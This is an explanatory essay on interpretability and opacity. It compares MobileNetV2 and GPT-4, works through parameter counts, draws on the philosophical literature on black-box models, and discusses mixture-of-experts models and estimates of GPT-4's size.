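# Neural networks as black boxes, from MobileNetV2 to GPT-4

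## Parameters, units and the two example networks

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many multiplications and additions. Engineers specify the order of those operations, but an automatic process called training sets the numbers used in them. People often call such a network a black box, either because its owner keeps the inside private or because nobody can explain the inside even when it is open to view. Many people believe the problem grows with size, so that a network with a few million of these numbers should be easier to inspect than one with a trillion. MobileNetV2 and GPT-4 are good test cases for this belief. MobileNetV2, which Google researchers published in 2018, labels photographs on a phone and contains about 3.5 million such numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, writes text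 and is vastly larger, though OpenAI has never disclosed its size.

### Layers, parameters and activations

A network does its arithmetic in stages, and each stage is a layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, which becomes the input of the next layer. Each number in the new list belongs to a unit, and the simplest kind of unit computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

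The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the unit's weights, b is its bias, and f is a fixed rule such as "replace anything below zero with zero". The weights and the bias are parameters, which training sets and which stay fixed while the network is in use. The result, a, is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.5 and −0.1 and a bias of 0.2. Inputs of 2 and 5 give an activation of 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Inputs of 2 and 15 give −0.3, which the rule turns into 0.

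Without the rule f, a hundred layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

A "unit" is a single neuron in a language model but a whole channel in an image network. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, usually three pixels by three, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers measuring how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Because filters reuse their weights, activations can far outnumber parameters. The first layer of MobileNetV2 has 32 filters with 27 weights each (nine for red, nine for green, nine for blue), or 864 in all, and it produces about 401,000 activations for every photograph.

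In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv2*, a public version of the network in a widely used programming library, every filter starts as random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so an untrained copy gives worthless answers. The training program runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network and measures how far the scores are from the right labels. It uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves each one very slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. In *MobileNetV2*, Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) used batches of 96 photographs and a step size that started at 0.045 and shrank by two percent after each pass through the data.

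People chose those settings, the photographs and the layout of the layers, but nobody chose the value of any particular weight or wrote down a reason for it. The same layout can hold quite different numbers. PyTorch offers two sets of parameters for MobileNetV2, produced by two training recipes. The network labels 71.878 percent of test photographs correctly with one set and 72.154 percent with the other.

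*Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article on reading networks from the inside, compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which a machine runs and people seldom read. In both cases everything is there, but almost no individual piece means anything on its own. The comparison may make networks seem a little easier to understand than they are, because most compiled programs were first written in a readable version, with names and comments, and a trained network never had one.

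### Features, circuits and ablation

Researchers trying to understand a network need to study larger pieces than single weights. One such piece is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's snout in a photograph. A feature can be represented by one unit or by a pattern across many. *Zoom In*, an essay on image networks, treats features as directions in the space of activations. Each unit in a layer has its own axis in this space, and the unit's activation is the coordinate along that axis. A feature represented by one unit lies along that unit's axis, while a feature spread across many units lies at an angle to the axes.

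A circuit is a set of connected units that carry out an identifiable part of the computation. In one image network, *Zoom In* traces how units that detect curves feed a unit that detects circles, and how detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. The weights between the units determine how these detectors combine. If the weight from a wheel unit to a car unit is large and positive, a wheel in the picture raises the car unit's activation.

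Ablation means switching off part of a network to see how its output changes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applies it to a network that sorts photographs by scene. The researchers removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy on each label fell. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal hurt most were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on the training photographs, then removed whole groups and measured the effect on photographs they had held back, to guard against a fluke in the ranking. Most of the network's accuracy on ski resorts came from the most important units. Ablation is needed to show that a unit affects the answer, because a unit might respond to snow without having any influence on the label.

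### MobileNetV2, counted by hand

Sandler and colleagues designed MobileNetV2 as an image classifier that could run on a phone. It took 75 milliseconds per photograph on one core of a Google Pixel 1, compared with 113 for its predecessor, MobileNetV1. It correctly labeled 72.0 percent of photographs in ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 labels, compared with 70.6 percent for MobileNetV1.

Most of the network consists of one design, the block, repeated with different widths. A block first applies 1×1 filters, which mix the channels at each position and usually produce six times as many channels. It then applies a separate 3×3 filter to each channel, without mixing the channels. Finally, another set of 1×1 filters mixes the channels down to a smaller number.

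The network clips every activation to the range from 0 to 6 after expanding and after filtering, but not after projecting. The reasoning is that clipping destroys information in the channel it acts on, which does little harm in a thick stack, where other channels may carry the same information, but more harm in a thin one. When Sandler and colleagues added clipping to the thin layers, performance fell by several percent. A shortcut also adds a block's input to its output where the two have the same shape.

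Their own example of a block takes 64 channels in, widens them to 384, and puts 128 out. Its weights are easy to count:

- expanding takes 64 × 384 = 24,576 weights;
- filtering takes 9 × 384 = 3,456;
- projecting takes 384 × 128 = 49,152.

That makes 77,184. The paper's formula for the amount of computation in a block gives the same number when divided by the picture size. For d′ input channels, d″ output channels, an expansion factor t and filters k pixels wide, the count is d′t(d′ + k² + d″), here 64 × 6 × (64 + 9 + 128).

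Only the filtering step uses neighbouring pixels, and it holds under five percent of the block's weights. Each of its filters covers a single channel, which accounts for much of the network's efficiency. An ordinary 3×3 convolution from 384 channels to 384 would need 1,327,104 weights for this step alone, because each filter would span all the channels.

No block in the finished network has exactly those widths (the nearest goes from 64 channels to 96), so the whole has to be added up from the paper's list of layers. The text and the list disagree. The text mentions 19 blocks and the list has 17. PyTorch's code also builds 17, and it leaves the expanding step out of the first block, where the expansion factor is 1 and there is nothing to expand. On that basis, for 1,000 labels:

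| Part of the network | Channels out | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 | 864 |
| 1 block | 16 | 800 |
| 2 blocks | 24 | 12,912 |
| 3 blocks | 32 | 37,392 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 177,984 |
| 3 blocks | 96 | 296,448 |
| 3 blocks | 160 | 784,320 |
| 1 block | 320 | 469,440 |
| 1×1 convolution | 1,280 | 409,600 |
| Final layer | 1,000 scores | 1,280,000 |
| **All weights** | | **3,469,760** |

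The final layer also has 1,000 biases, one per label. The convolutions have no biases and use batch normalisation instead, which brings each channel's activations to a standard range and then applies a scale and a shift learned in training. The scale and shift add two parameters for each of 17,056 channels, or 34,112. This brings the network's total to 3,504,872 parameters, the same figure as in PyTorch's code.

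Sandler and colleagues report 3.4 million parameters. That matches the count of weights alone, in millions, truncated to one decimal place, though they do not explain how they counted. A later experiment offers a partial check on the larger figure. In *Efficient Deep Learning Architectures for Fast Identification of Bacterial Strains*, Gallardo García, Jarquín Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) replaced the final layer of PyTorch's version with one that has 32 outputs, one for each kind of bacterium in their photographs. By the count above, the modified network should have 2,264,864 parameters, and they report 2.264 million.

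The swap removed more than a third of the network, because the original final layer holds 1,281,000 parameters. It is also the simplest layer to describe. The earlier layers reduce a photograph to 1,280 numbers, and the final layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a bias. Doubling the number of labels would add well over a million parameters, but the network would process the picture in the same way up to the last step. So even in a small network, the parameter count is only a rough guide to how much there is to understand.

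### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a document. A transformer is a network whose blocks have two main parts: attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. When researchers speak of units in a language model, they usually mean the neurons in the feed-forward networks. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor, has 96 blocks. OpenAI did not disclose how many GPT-4 has.

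*Conceptual Model Interpreter for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the loop that GPT models in general use to generate text. The model takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for each candidate for the next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. In pre-training, the network predicted the next token in a large body of public and licensed text, and training adjusted the parameters to make the real next token more probable. Training set MobileNetV2's filters on the same principle, but with a label as the target instead of the next token. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judged the model's answers, and training adjusted the parameters to make the kind they preferred more likely. GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of test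 takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in around the bottom tenth. OpenAI attributes such results mainly to pre-training because the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions with and without the second stage.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately forecast the network's final prediction error on a body of computer code, according to the same report. It used the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the error, C is the computing power used for training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to much smaller models. Nobody chose GPT-4's parameters, and OpenAI's engineers could make this forecast without knowing what any one of them would be or what any unit would do. They add that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

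OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that GPT-4o would replace it in ChatGPT on April 30. GPT-4 stayed available for a while through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the original March 2023 version went offline on March 26, 2026. It gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version, which by then handled requests for plain "gpt-4". In November 2026, GPT-4 was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown. Models that have been shut down take no requests through the standard API, so outside researchers can no longer use it to rerun old experiments on GPT-4. MobileNetV2, which is eight years old, can still be downloaded as a 13.6-megabyte file.

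### A score for each label, or a page of text

MobileNetV2 takes a photograph and returns 1,000 scores, one for each label on a fixed list, always in the same order. The list in PyTorch's *torchvision.models.mobilenet_v2* starts with tench (a freshwater fish), goldfish and great white shark. The label with the highest score counts as the answer. If the photograph shows something not on the list, the answer is still one of the 1,000 labels.

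GPT-4 also accepted images. OpenAI gave it a three-panel image of a phone with what looks like a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port and asked what was funny. The model described each panel and explained that the joke was the absurdity of plugging a large, outdated connector into a small, modern port. There was no predefined list of possible answers, and a differently worded explanation could have been just as good, so correctness is much harder to define here than for a label.

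GPT-4 was more like MobileNetV2 than its output suggests. A single run of GPT-4 also ended in a fixed-length list of scores, one for each token it could produce, so in that narrow sense it too was a classifier. But GPT-4 ran repeatedly to write an answer, choosing one token each time. A question about why MobileNetV2 chose "tench" concerns one score from one run. A 300-token answer from GPT-4 took 300 choices, each of which depended on the tokens already chosen, so no single score can explain the whole answer.

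## What it means to call a neural network a black box

### Withheld and not understood

People call a neural network a black box for two reasons, and both apply to some models. A network is withheld if its owner keeps the parameters or the design from the person asking. It is not understood if nobody can explain in usable terms why an input leads to a particular output, even with the parameters in view. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) draws much the same distinction, between proprietary functions and functions too complicated for any human to comprehend.

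An owner can end a network's secrecy by publishing a file, but people may still not understand how the network works. Rudin points out that outsiders studying a complicated public model at least know its input variables and the form of its calculation, so they can start to analyze it. They may not even be able to send test inputs to a proprietary model, however simple it is. Secrecy can also encourage owners to make their models more complicated, because outsiders could easily reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs.

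The formula for COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, is a trade secret. Experts designed the score from surveys, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin judges from the published documentation that people could interpret the formula if they could see it. Because it is secret, outsiders can't read it to check whether it includes race. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica fitted their own linear formula to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that their formula only imitated COMPAS, which seems to be nonlinear. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, a linear imitation can wrongly attribute to race part of a nonlinear effect of age or criminal history.

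Anyone can download MobileNetV2's code and all 3.5 million of its parameters, but no one can tell from reading them why the network classified a particular photograph as "tench".

### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers tend to write "opaque" where engineers write "black box", and much of their discussion goes back to *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the steps that bear on justifying or explaining the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all because of the person's nature. Humphreys thought most scientific simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because no individual or group could in practice reproduce or understand such fast and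 complex computations.

What counts as "relevant" depends on the person. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another skips it as trivial. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies this point to machine learning, using the example of a bank's system for scoring loan applications. The teller who types in an application needs to know what the fields mean and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system needs to know how its parameters or internal features turn the application into a score. An examiner has to establish whether the system complies with privacy and discrimination law. A printout of the parameters would be no use to the teller and not much use to the examiner. It may not be enough even for the engineer, because networks often represent abstract properties that do not correspond to individual parameters.

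Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat opacity as a property of the system and others as a matter of the person's situation. Humphreys defines it as a relation between the system and the person, so a statement that a network is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies to whom and for what purpose.

Jenna Burrell's much-cited 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* sorts opacity by its source. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise the sources as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. In the case of secrecy, the company or state withholds the model. Technical illiteracy affects people who could open the file but not read the code, and a programming course would help them. Scale and complexity make a model opaque even to an expert with full access. *On Epistemic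 Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, treats this third source as a variant of Humphreys's notion. Burrell lists scale and complexity together, but something can be very large without being complicated in any way that matters.

### Following the steps

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives three more concrete criteria. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output, using the model's parameters, in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third criterion, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

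Researchers still use these terms, though not always in the same way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by all three and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them. But it uses algorithmic transparency to mean that people can examine the mathematical path from input to output, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also applies the phrase to the procedure that produces the output. A downloadable neural network is arguably transparent in this sense, but not in Lipton's.

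Simulatability has the advantage of being measurable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people with multiple-choice questions about the output of mathematical formulas and counted the correct answers. For decomposability, it asked how a formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval.

MobileNetV2 fails the simulatability test by a wide margin. Its first layer applies 864 weights at each of 12,544 positions in the photograph, for a total of about 10.8 million multiplications. A person who took ten seconds over each one and worked eight hours a day would need more than ten years to finish that layer. Lipton argues that a linear formula with enough terms, a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that human beings have none of the three kinds of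 transparency.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives reasons to doubt that the ten years would be well spent. She first sets aside the speed that Humphreys emphasised, because even the simplest modern calculation runs too fast to watch, but anyone can examine it afterwards. Her main objection is that following one input to one output does not make the whole program transparent. The route might be an easy one, such as one that leads to an error message. Even someone who had checked every step might not see how the steps combine or how much each contributes to the result.

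Creel therefore divides transparency by what a person knows:

- functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, as a set of high-level rules;
- structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm;
- run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmic rays, for example, can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and an astronomer who knew the program perfectly would not find the fault by rereading it. With a small enough neural network, an expert can trace every neuron's response to a new image but still lacks functional transparency, because nobody can state the rules that the trained weights carry out.

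### How a network learns and what it learns

Doboszewski and Elder describe a 2022 paper in which Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Stein and Raidl (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Prediction opacity means not knowing which real-world patterns the trained network encodes. Learning opacity, which they think researchers have neglected, means not understanding how the weights change during training.

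Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, appear to disagree, since they describe the training of networks as transparent, but the two papers mean different things by understanding. The rule for a single update is well known and fits in a few lines of code, and students in a first course on machine learning often write the training procedure themselves. The effect of a great many updates is much less clear and can surprise the people running them. In grokking, for example, a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

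Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the random starting weights can change the outcome. Training also involves feedback, because each update changes the weights used to compute the next one. Finally, the outcome depends on the particular training data. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is permanent. This would apply even to a small model like MobileNetV2, whose training has the same three properties.

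The kind of opacity that matters depends on the question. Explaining why a network refused a loan requires understanding the trained network, but explaining how it came to treat two groups of applicants differently may also require understanding its training.

### Complexity, randomness, unpredictability and error

A computation too long for anyone to check can still be transparent in the sense that matters here. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than a month. No human can check every step of the result, but Duede and Davey call the program mathematically transparent because Appel and Haken could say at any point which case it was checking and how, and it did what they would have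 done by hand. Duede and Davey compare it with an imagined neural network, trained to recognise which cases four colours can handle, that finishes the job in about a minute. An observer might know which case that network was processing but not how it was judging the case.

A complex neural network can learn simple representations. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reviews many cases in which deep networks did so for physical systems, and warns against assuming that a complex model cannot yield understanding.

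Being a black box is different from being random. A lottery machine is random by design, but everyone can see how it works. MobileNetV2 gives the same photograph the same scores every time on the same machine, yet it is still not understood. GPT-4 usually did involve chance, but only in the sampling rule that picked each token, which is one of the easiest parts of the system to explain.

Opacity is also different from unpredictability. Creel notes that the only way to find out the result of some programs is to run them, however well a person knows the code. Conversely, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final prediction error without knowing what any parameter would be. Most people could predict that MobileNetV2 will label a clear photograph of a goldfish "goldfish" without knowing how it does so.

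A model's transparency does not determine whether it is reliable. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can use opaque machine-learning methods to make images of black holes if independent methods check the results, just as scientists can trust an instrument without a full account of how it works. This condition is demanding, because many users of a network have no second method to compare it with. Opacity also makes errors harder to trace. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter in which the outdoor air was rated good, although it was dangerously bad according to other models. BreezoMeter's model was proprietary, and Rudin concludes that outsiders will never learn what went wrong.

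### Six cases

We can now apply the definitions to the two example networks and to four other cases, two of them imaginary. Kimi K3 is an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Case | Size | Withheld? | Not understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million parameters | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Never disclosed | Yes | Yes, for the most part |
| Kimi K3 | Larger than GPT-4's reported size | No | Yes, for the most part |
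| COMPAS | More than 130 factors | Yes | Perhaps only because it is withheld |
| Linear formula | 3.5 million coefficients | No | Only partly |
| Lookup table | A trillion rows | No | Depends on what filled it |

OpenAI chose to keep GPT-4 private. Its size did not force that choice, since Moonshot made a larger model, Kimi K3, public. The three networks provide less evidence about whether size prevents understanding, because none of them is understood. MobileNetV2 shows only that a network can be small by current standards and still not be understood. Looking at large things that are not networks, and at a small thing that is hard to see into, helps separate the effect of size from the effect of being a neural network.

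COMPAS uses about 130 factors, far fewer than any network has parameters, but that doesn't help a defendant understand its predictions. The factors may not even improve those predictions. Rudin compares COMPAS with a machine-learned list of three rules, which is about equally accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant could check that prediction in seconds. The longer COMPAS form is also more prone to errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error.

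Now suppose a formula forecasts tomorrow's temperature in a city from 3.5 million instrument readings:

forecast = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A linear formula that forecasts temperature from millions of weather readings can have about as many parameters as MobileNetV2. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than three years of eight-hour days to calculate one forecast, so the formula is not simulatable, meaning that a person cannot work through it in a reasonable time. But the effect of each coefficient is easy to state. If reading number 48,210 rises by one unit, the forecast changes by that reading's coefficient, whatever the other readings are. If today's forecast is three degrees above yesterday's, a meteorologist can have a computer multiply each reading's change by its coefficient. The products add up to exactly three degrees, and sorting them shows which readings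 contributed most.

Most neural networks offer nothing like this, because their units are not linear. In the earlier example, the unit's second input has a weight of −0.1. When the inputs are 2 and 5, raising the second by one lowers the activation by 0.1, but when they are 2 and 15, the activation is already zero and raising the second changes nothing. The effect of the weight therefore depends on the unit's inputs, which in a deep network depend on the layers before. A 2023 paper by Søgaard, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise, examines five features that might make deep networks opaque, including size and nonlinearity.

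The long formula can also be hard to interpret. The three degrees might be the sum of millions of tiny contributions, none large enough to be worth mentioning. Coefficients can mislead, too. In Lipton's example of a formula for flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the inputs are unlabeled columns of numbers, the coefficients explain very little. The formula's size makes it harder to understand, mainly because no one can take it all in at once, but anyone can still find out exactly what a given part does.

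The lookup table is larger still. If it lists every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999,999 with their product, it has a trillion rows, and reading it at one row per second would take about 31,700 years. But the rows are in order, so a search that keeps halving the table finds any row in at most 40 comparisons. Lipton makes a similar observation about decision trees, whose total size can grow much faster than the work needed to get an answer. He suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the model's size and the other on that work. The multiplication table is not opaque in either sense, since one short sentence describes every row.

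A second table of the same size could list a trillion possible loan applications and a neural network's decision on each. Looking up a decision would be just as simple, but an applicant who asked why the bank refused could learn only that the row for that application contains a refusal, because the table gives no reasons. Both tables have a trillion rows, so size cannot explain why only the first is easy to understand. How easy a table is to understand depends on whether a short description covers its rows and whether anybody has found that description.

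### "It is only arithmetic"

Some computer scientists think the complaint that neural networks are black boxes is confused. A network's engineers can inspect its code and every weight, and a computer can print, in order, each multiplication the network performs on a given input. Robin K. Hill, in a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, answers the claim that nobody understands how large AI models work by calling deep learning a "number-crunching white box". On this view, people are puzzled because they expect a network that recognises dogs to contain a node for wet noses and another for fur. But people themselves may recognise dogs by the gait or the tilt of the head without being able to say so, and a system that starts from pixels need not divide the world up as people do.

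Hill offers a good corrective to talk of machines with unknowable minds, and is right that human categories have no privileged place in a network. But Hill goes too far in calling the search for meaningful nodes misguided. The ablation experiment on ski resorts found such nodes, and the network's answers depended on them. Whether a network contains features that people can name is an empirical question.

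A formula can be correct without specifying what its parts stand for. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect every weight and compute with it, but says they remain "largely semantically unintelligible". In an ordinary linear regression, the variables correspond to things in the world, such as income or age, so a reader can see directly how the formula relates them. The intermediate numbers in a trained network usually have no such labels.

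Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem with a glass of water. A computer that tracked every molecule in the glass would produce "a mountain of computer tape", with nothing on it labelled as turbulence or temperature. Although the tape would be complete, physicists understand the water better with those concepts than with the tape alone. They already had many of the concepts they needed for water, but researchers studying a trained network often have to work out what the useful concepts are. Wetzel and colleagues caution that the features a network tracks may look arbitrary to people even after they are identified.

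A sceptic could accept all this and still say that nothing is hidden and only a convenient summary is missing. That seems correct, which is why "withheld" and "not understood" need separate names. But a convenient summary matters a great deal when the complete account of how a network processes a single photograph runs to millions of multiplications.

### What would count as opening the box

If printing the arithmetic is not enough, we need another way to tell whether a person understands a network. One test is whether they can predict how it will behave on new inputs without running it. Wetzel and colleagues mention a similar standard from the philosophy of science, by which physicists show that they understand a theory by anticipating its consequences without a full derivation. The new inputs should include unusual ones, because people can often guess the label for a clear picture of a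 goldfish without understanding the network.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, and an explanation of it that uses race. Because race is correlated with both, the explanation could match the model's predictions fairly well even though the model never used race. An explanation should therefore also identify causes, meaning the parts of the input and of the network that produced the output. Researchers can test it by changing those parts and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Ablation is one way to do this for the units inside a network. When a developer withholds a model, outsiders can at best change the inputs.

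Understanding should also help people find and repair faults, which is one of Creel's main reasons for wanting transparency. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on some of the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and not anything medical. A complete record of the network's multiplications would have included this mistake but would not have made it apparent. Once researchers know about the word, they can cover it up, see which diagnoses change, and retrain the network on images without it. They can fix this fault while most of the network remains unexplained.

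## How parameter counts compare, and what is known of GPT-4's size

Anyone can count the parameters of a network whose files are public. GPT-4's files are not, so the only figures for its size come from leaks and indirect estimates, which range from a few hundred billion to about two trillion parameters.

### Published counts

The table lists eight networks whose developers disclosed their parameter counts. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are GPT-4's predecessors. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words in a text. The last three are Chinese open-weight models from 2026. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), an article for the research group Epoch AI, gives the counts for GPT-1 and GPT-3. Willison's *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models* gives those for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max come from NVIDIA, and those for Kimi K3 come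 from the model description in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Network | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 3.5 million | All | 7 MB |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | All | 234 MB |
| BERT (large version) | 2018 | 340 million | All | 680 MB |
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 2019 | 1.5 billion | All | 3 GB |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | All | 350 GB |
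| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.8 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB |

The last column assumes the same number of bytes per parameter for every network, but real files differ. MobileNetV2's file is about twice as large as the table suggests, because it uses four bytes per parameter. Kimi K3's files take about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, a little over a quarter of the figure in the table. During the later stages of training, Moonshot adapted the model to a compact format called MXFP4, which stores each weight as one of 16 values and keeps a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Even so, few people can run it. The setup suggested in a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the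 Firefox browser, has 64 or more specialised chips. vLLM, a program many companies use to serve models, needs at least eight of NVIDIA's large GB300 chips to run Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release when its parameters became public in July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Until then the largest Chinese models had been DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, both with 1.6 trillion parameters, Shepparton News reported. It is unclear whether anyone has since released a model larger than Kimi K3. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; plans full model weights release* describes as a 3-trillion-parameter model. But Moonshot itself calls the model "3T-class", a term it also uses for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It describes the new model as an upgrade of Kimi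 K3 with more computing power in the later stages of training, so the two may well be the same size.

### Total and active parameters in Kimi K3

GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token, while the three largest models in the table use three or four percent of theirs because they are mixtures of experts. In such a model, a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The name is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts their subjects, and an expert need not specialise in anything a person would recognise as a topic.

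Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and all but one contain 896 experts each. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, describes how one of these layers processes a token. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router uses weighted sums of these numbers to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each expert. It adds a fixed correction to each score and selects the 16 experts with the highest totals. The layer then combines the 16 experts' outputs, weighting them by the uncorrected scores, so the corrections affect only the selection.

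The experts work on a compressed list of 3,584 numbers. In symbols, the layer's output is

y = s(x) + U(a₁f₁(z) + a₂f₂(z) + … + a₁₆f₁₆(z))

Here x is the incoming list and z is the compressed one. The f's are the selected experts and the a's are their weights. The matrix U expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers, and s(x) is the output of two shared experts, which process every token.

Each of the 896 experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, so the layer's weights are easy to add up:

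- one expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33,030,144;
- all 896 experts have 29,595,009,024;
- the two shared experts have 132,120,576;
- the router and the matrices that compress and expand the list have 57,802,752.

Each of the 92 layers with experts has 29.8 billion parameters. Together they have 2.74 trillion, which is nearly the whole model. A single expert has more than nine times as many parameters as MobileNetV2. For each token, a layer uses 16 experts and the shared parts. That is about 718 million parameters per layer, or 66 billion across the 92 layers. The rest of Moonshot's 104 billion active parameters are in other parts of the network, such as attention.

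A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, while its active count determines roughly how much arithmetic each token takes. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but fewer active ones.

Neither count compares directly with MobileNetV2's, because MobileNetV2's filters reuse their weights across the picture. Sandler and colleagues report that it processes one photograph with about 300 million multiplications, which is about 85 per parameter, whereas a language model multiplies by each active parameter about once per token. So although Kimi K3 has 800,000 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, it needs only about 350 times as much arithmetic to process a token as MobileNetV2 needs to process a photograph.

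A larger model does not necessarily have a more complicated design, either. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Kimi K3 scales up an earlier Moonshot design 58-fold while keeping the same ratio of two kinds of attention. About a quarter of its layers draw directly on all the earlier text, and the others keep a running summary of it. Most of the growth comes from more and bigger copies of the same parts.

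### GPT-4's missing number

In its technical report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer but declined to give further details about its architecture, including its size, or about the hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

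All the figures given for GPT-4's size are unconfirmed. In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported 1 trillion parameters, in an article that drew on interviews with people familiar with OpenAI's history. That June the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, a total of 1.76 trillion.

The most detailed account, and the main source of the 1.8 trillion figure, came in July 2023 from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. It described GPT-4 as a mixture of 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, two of which processed each token, plus about 55 billion shared parameters for attention. These figures give a total of 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion parameters, with 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion active for each token, usually rounded to 280 billion.

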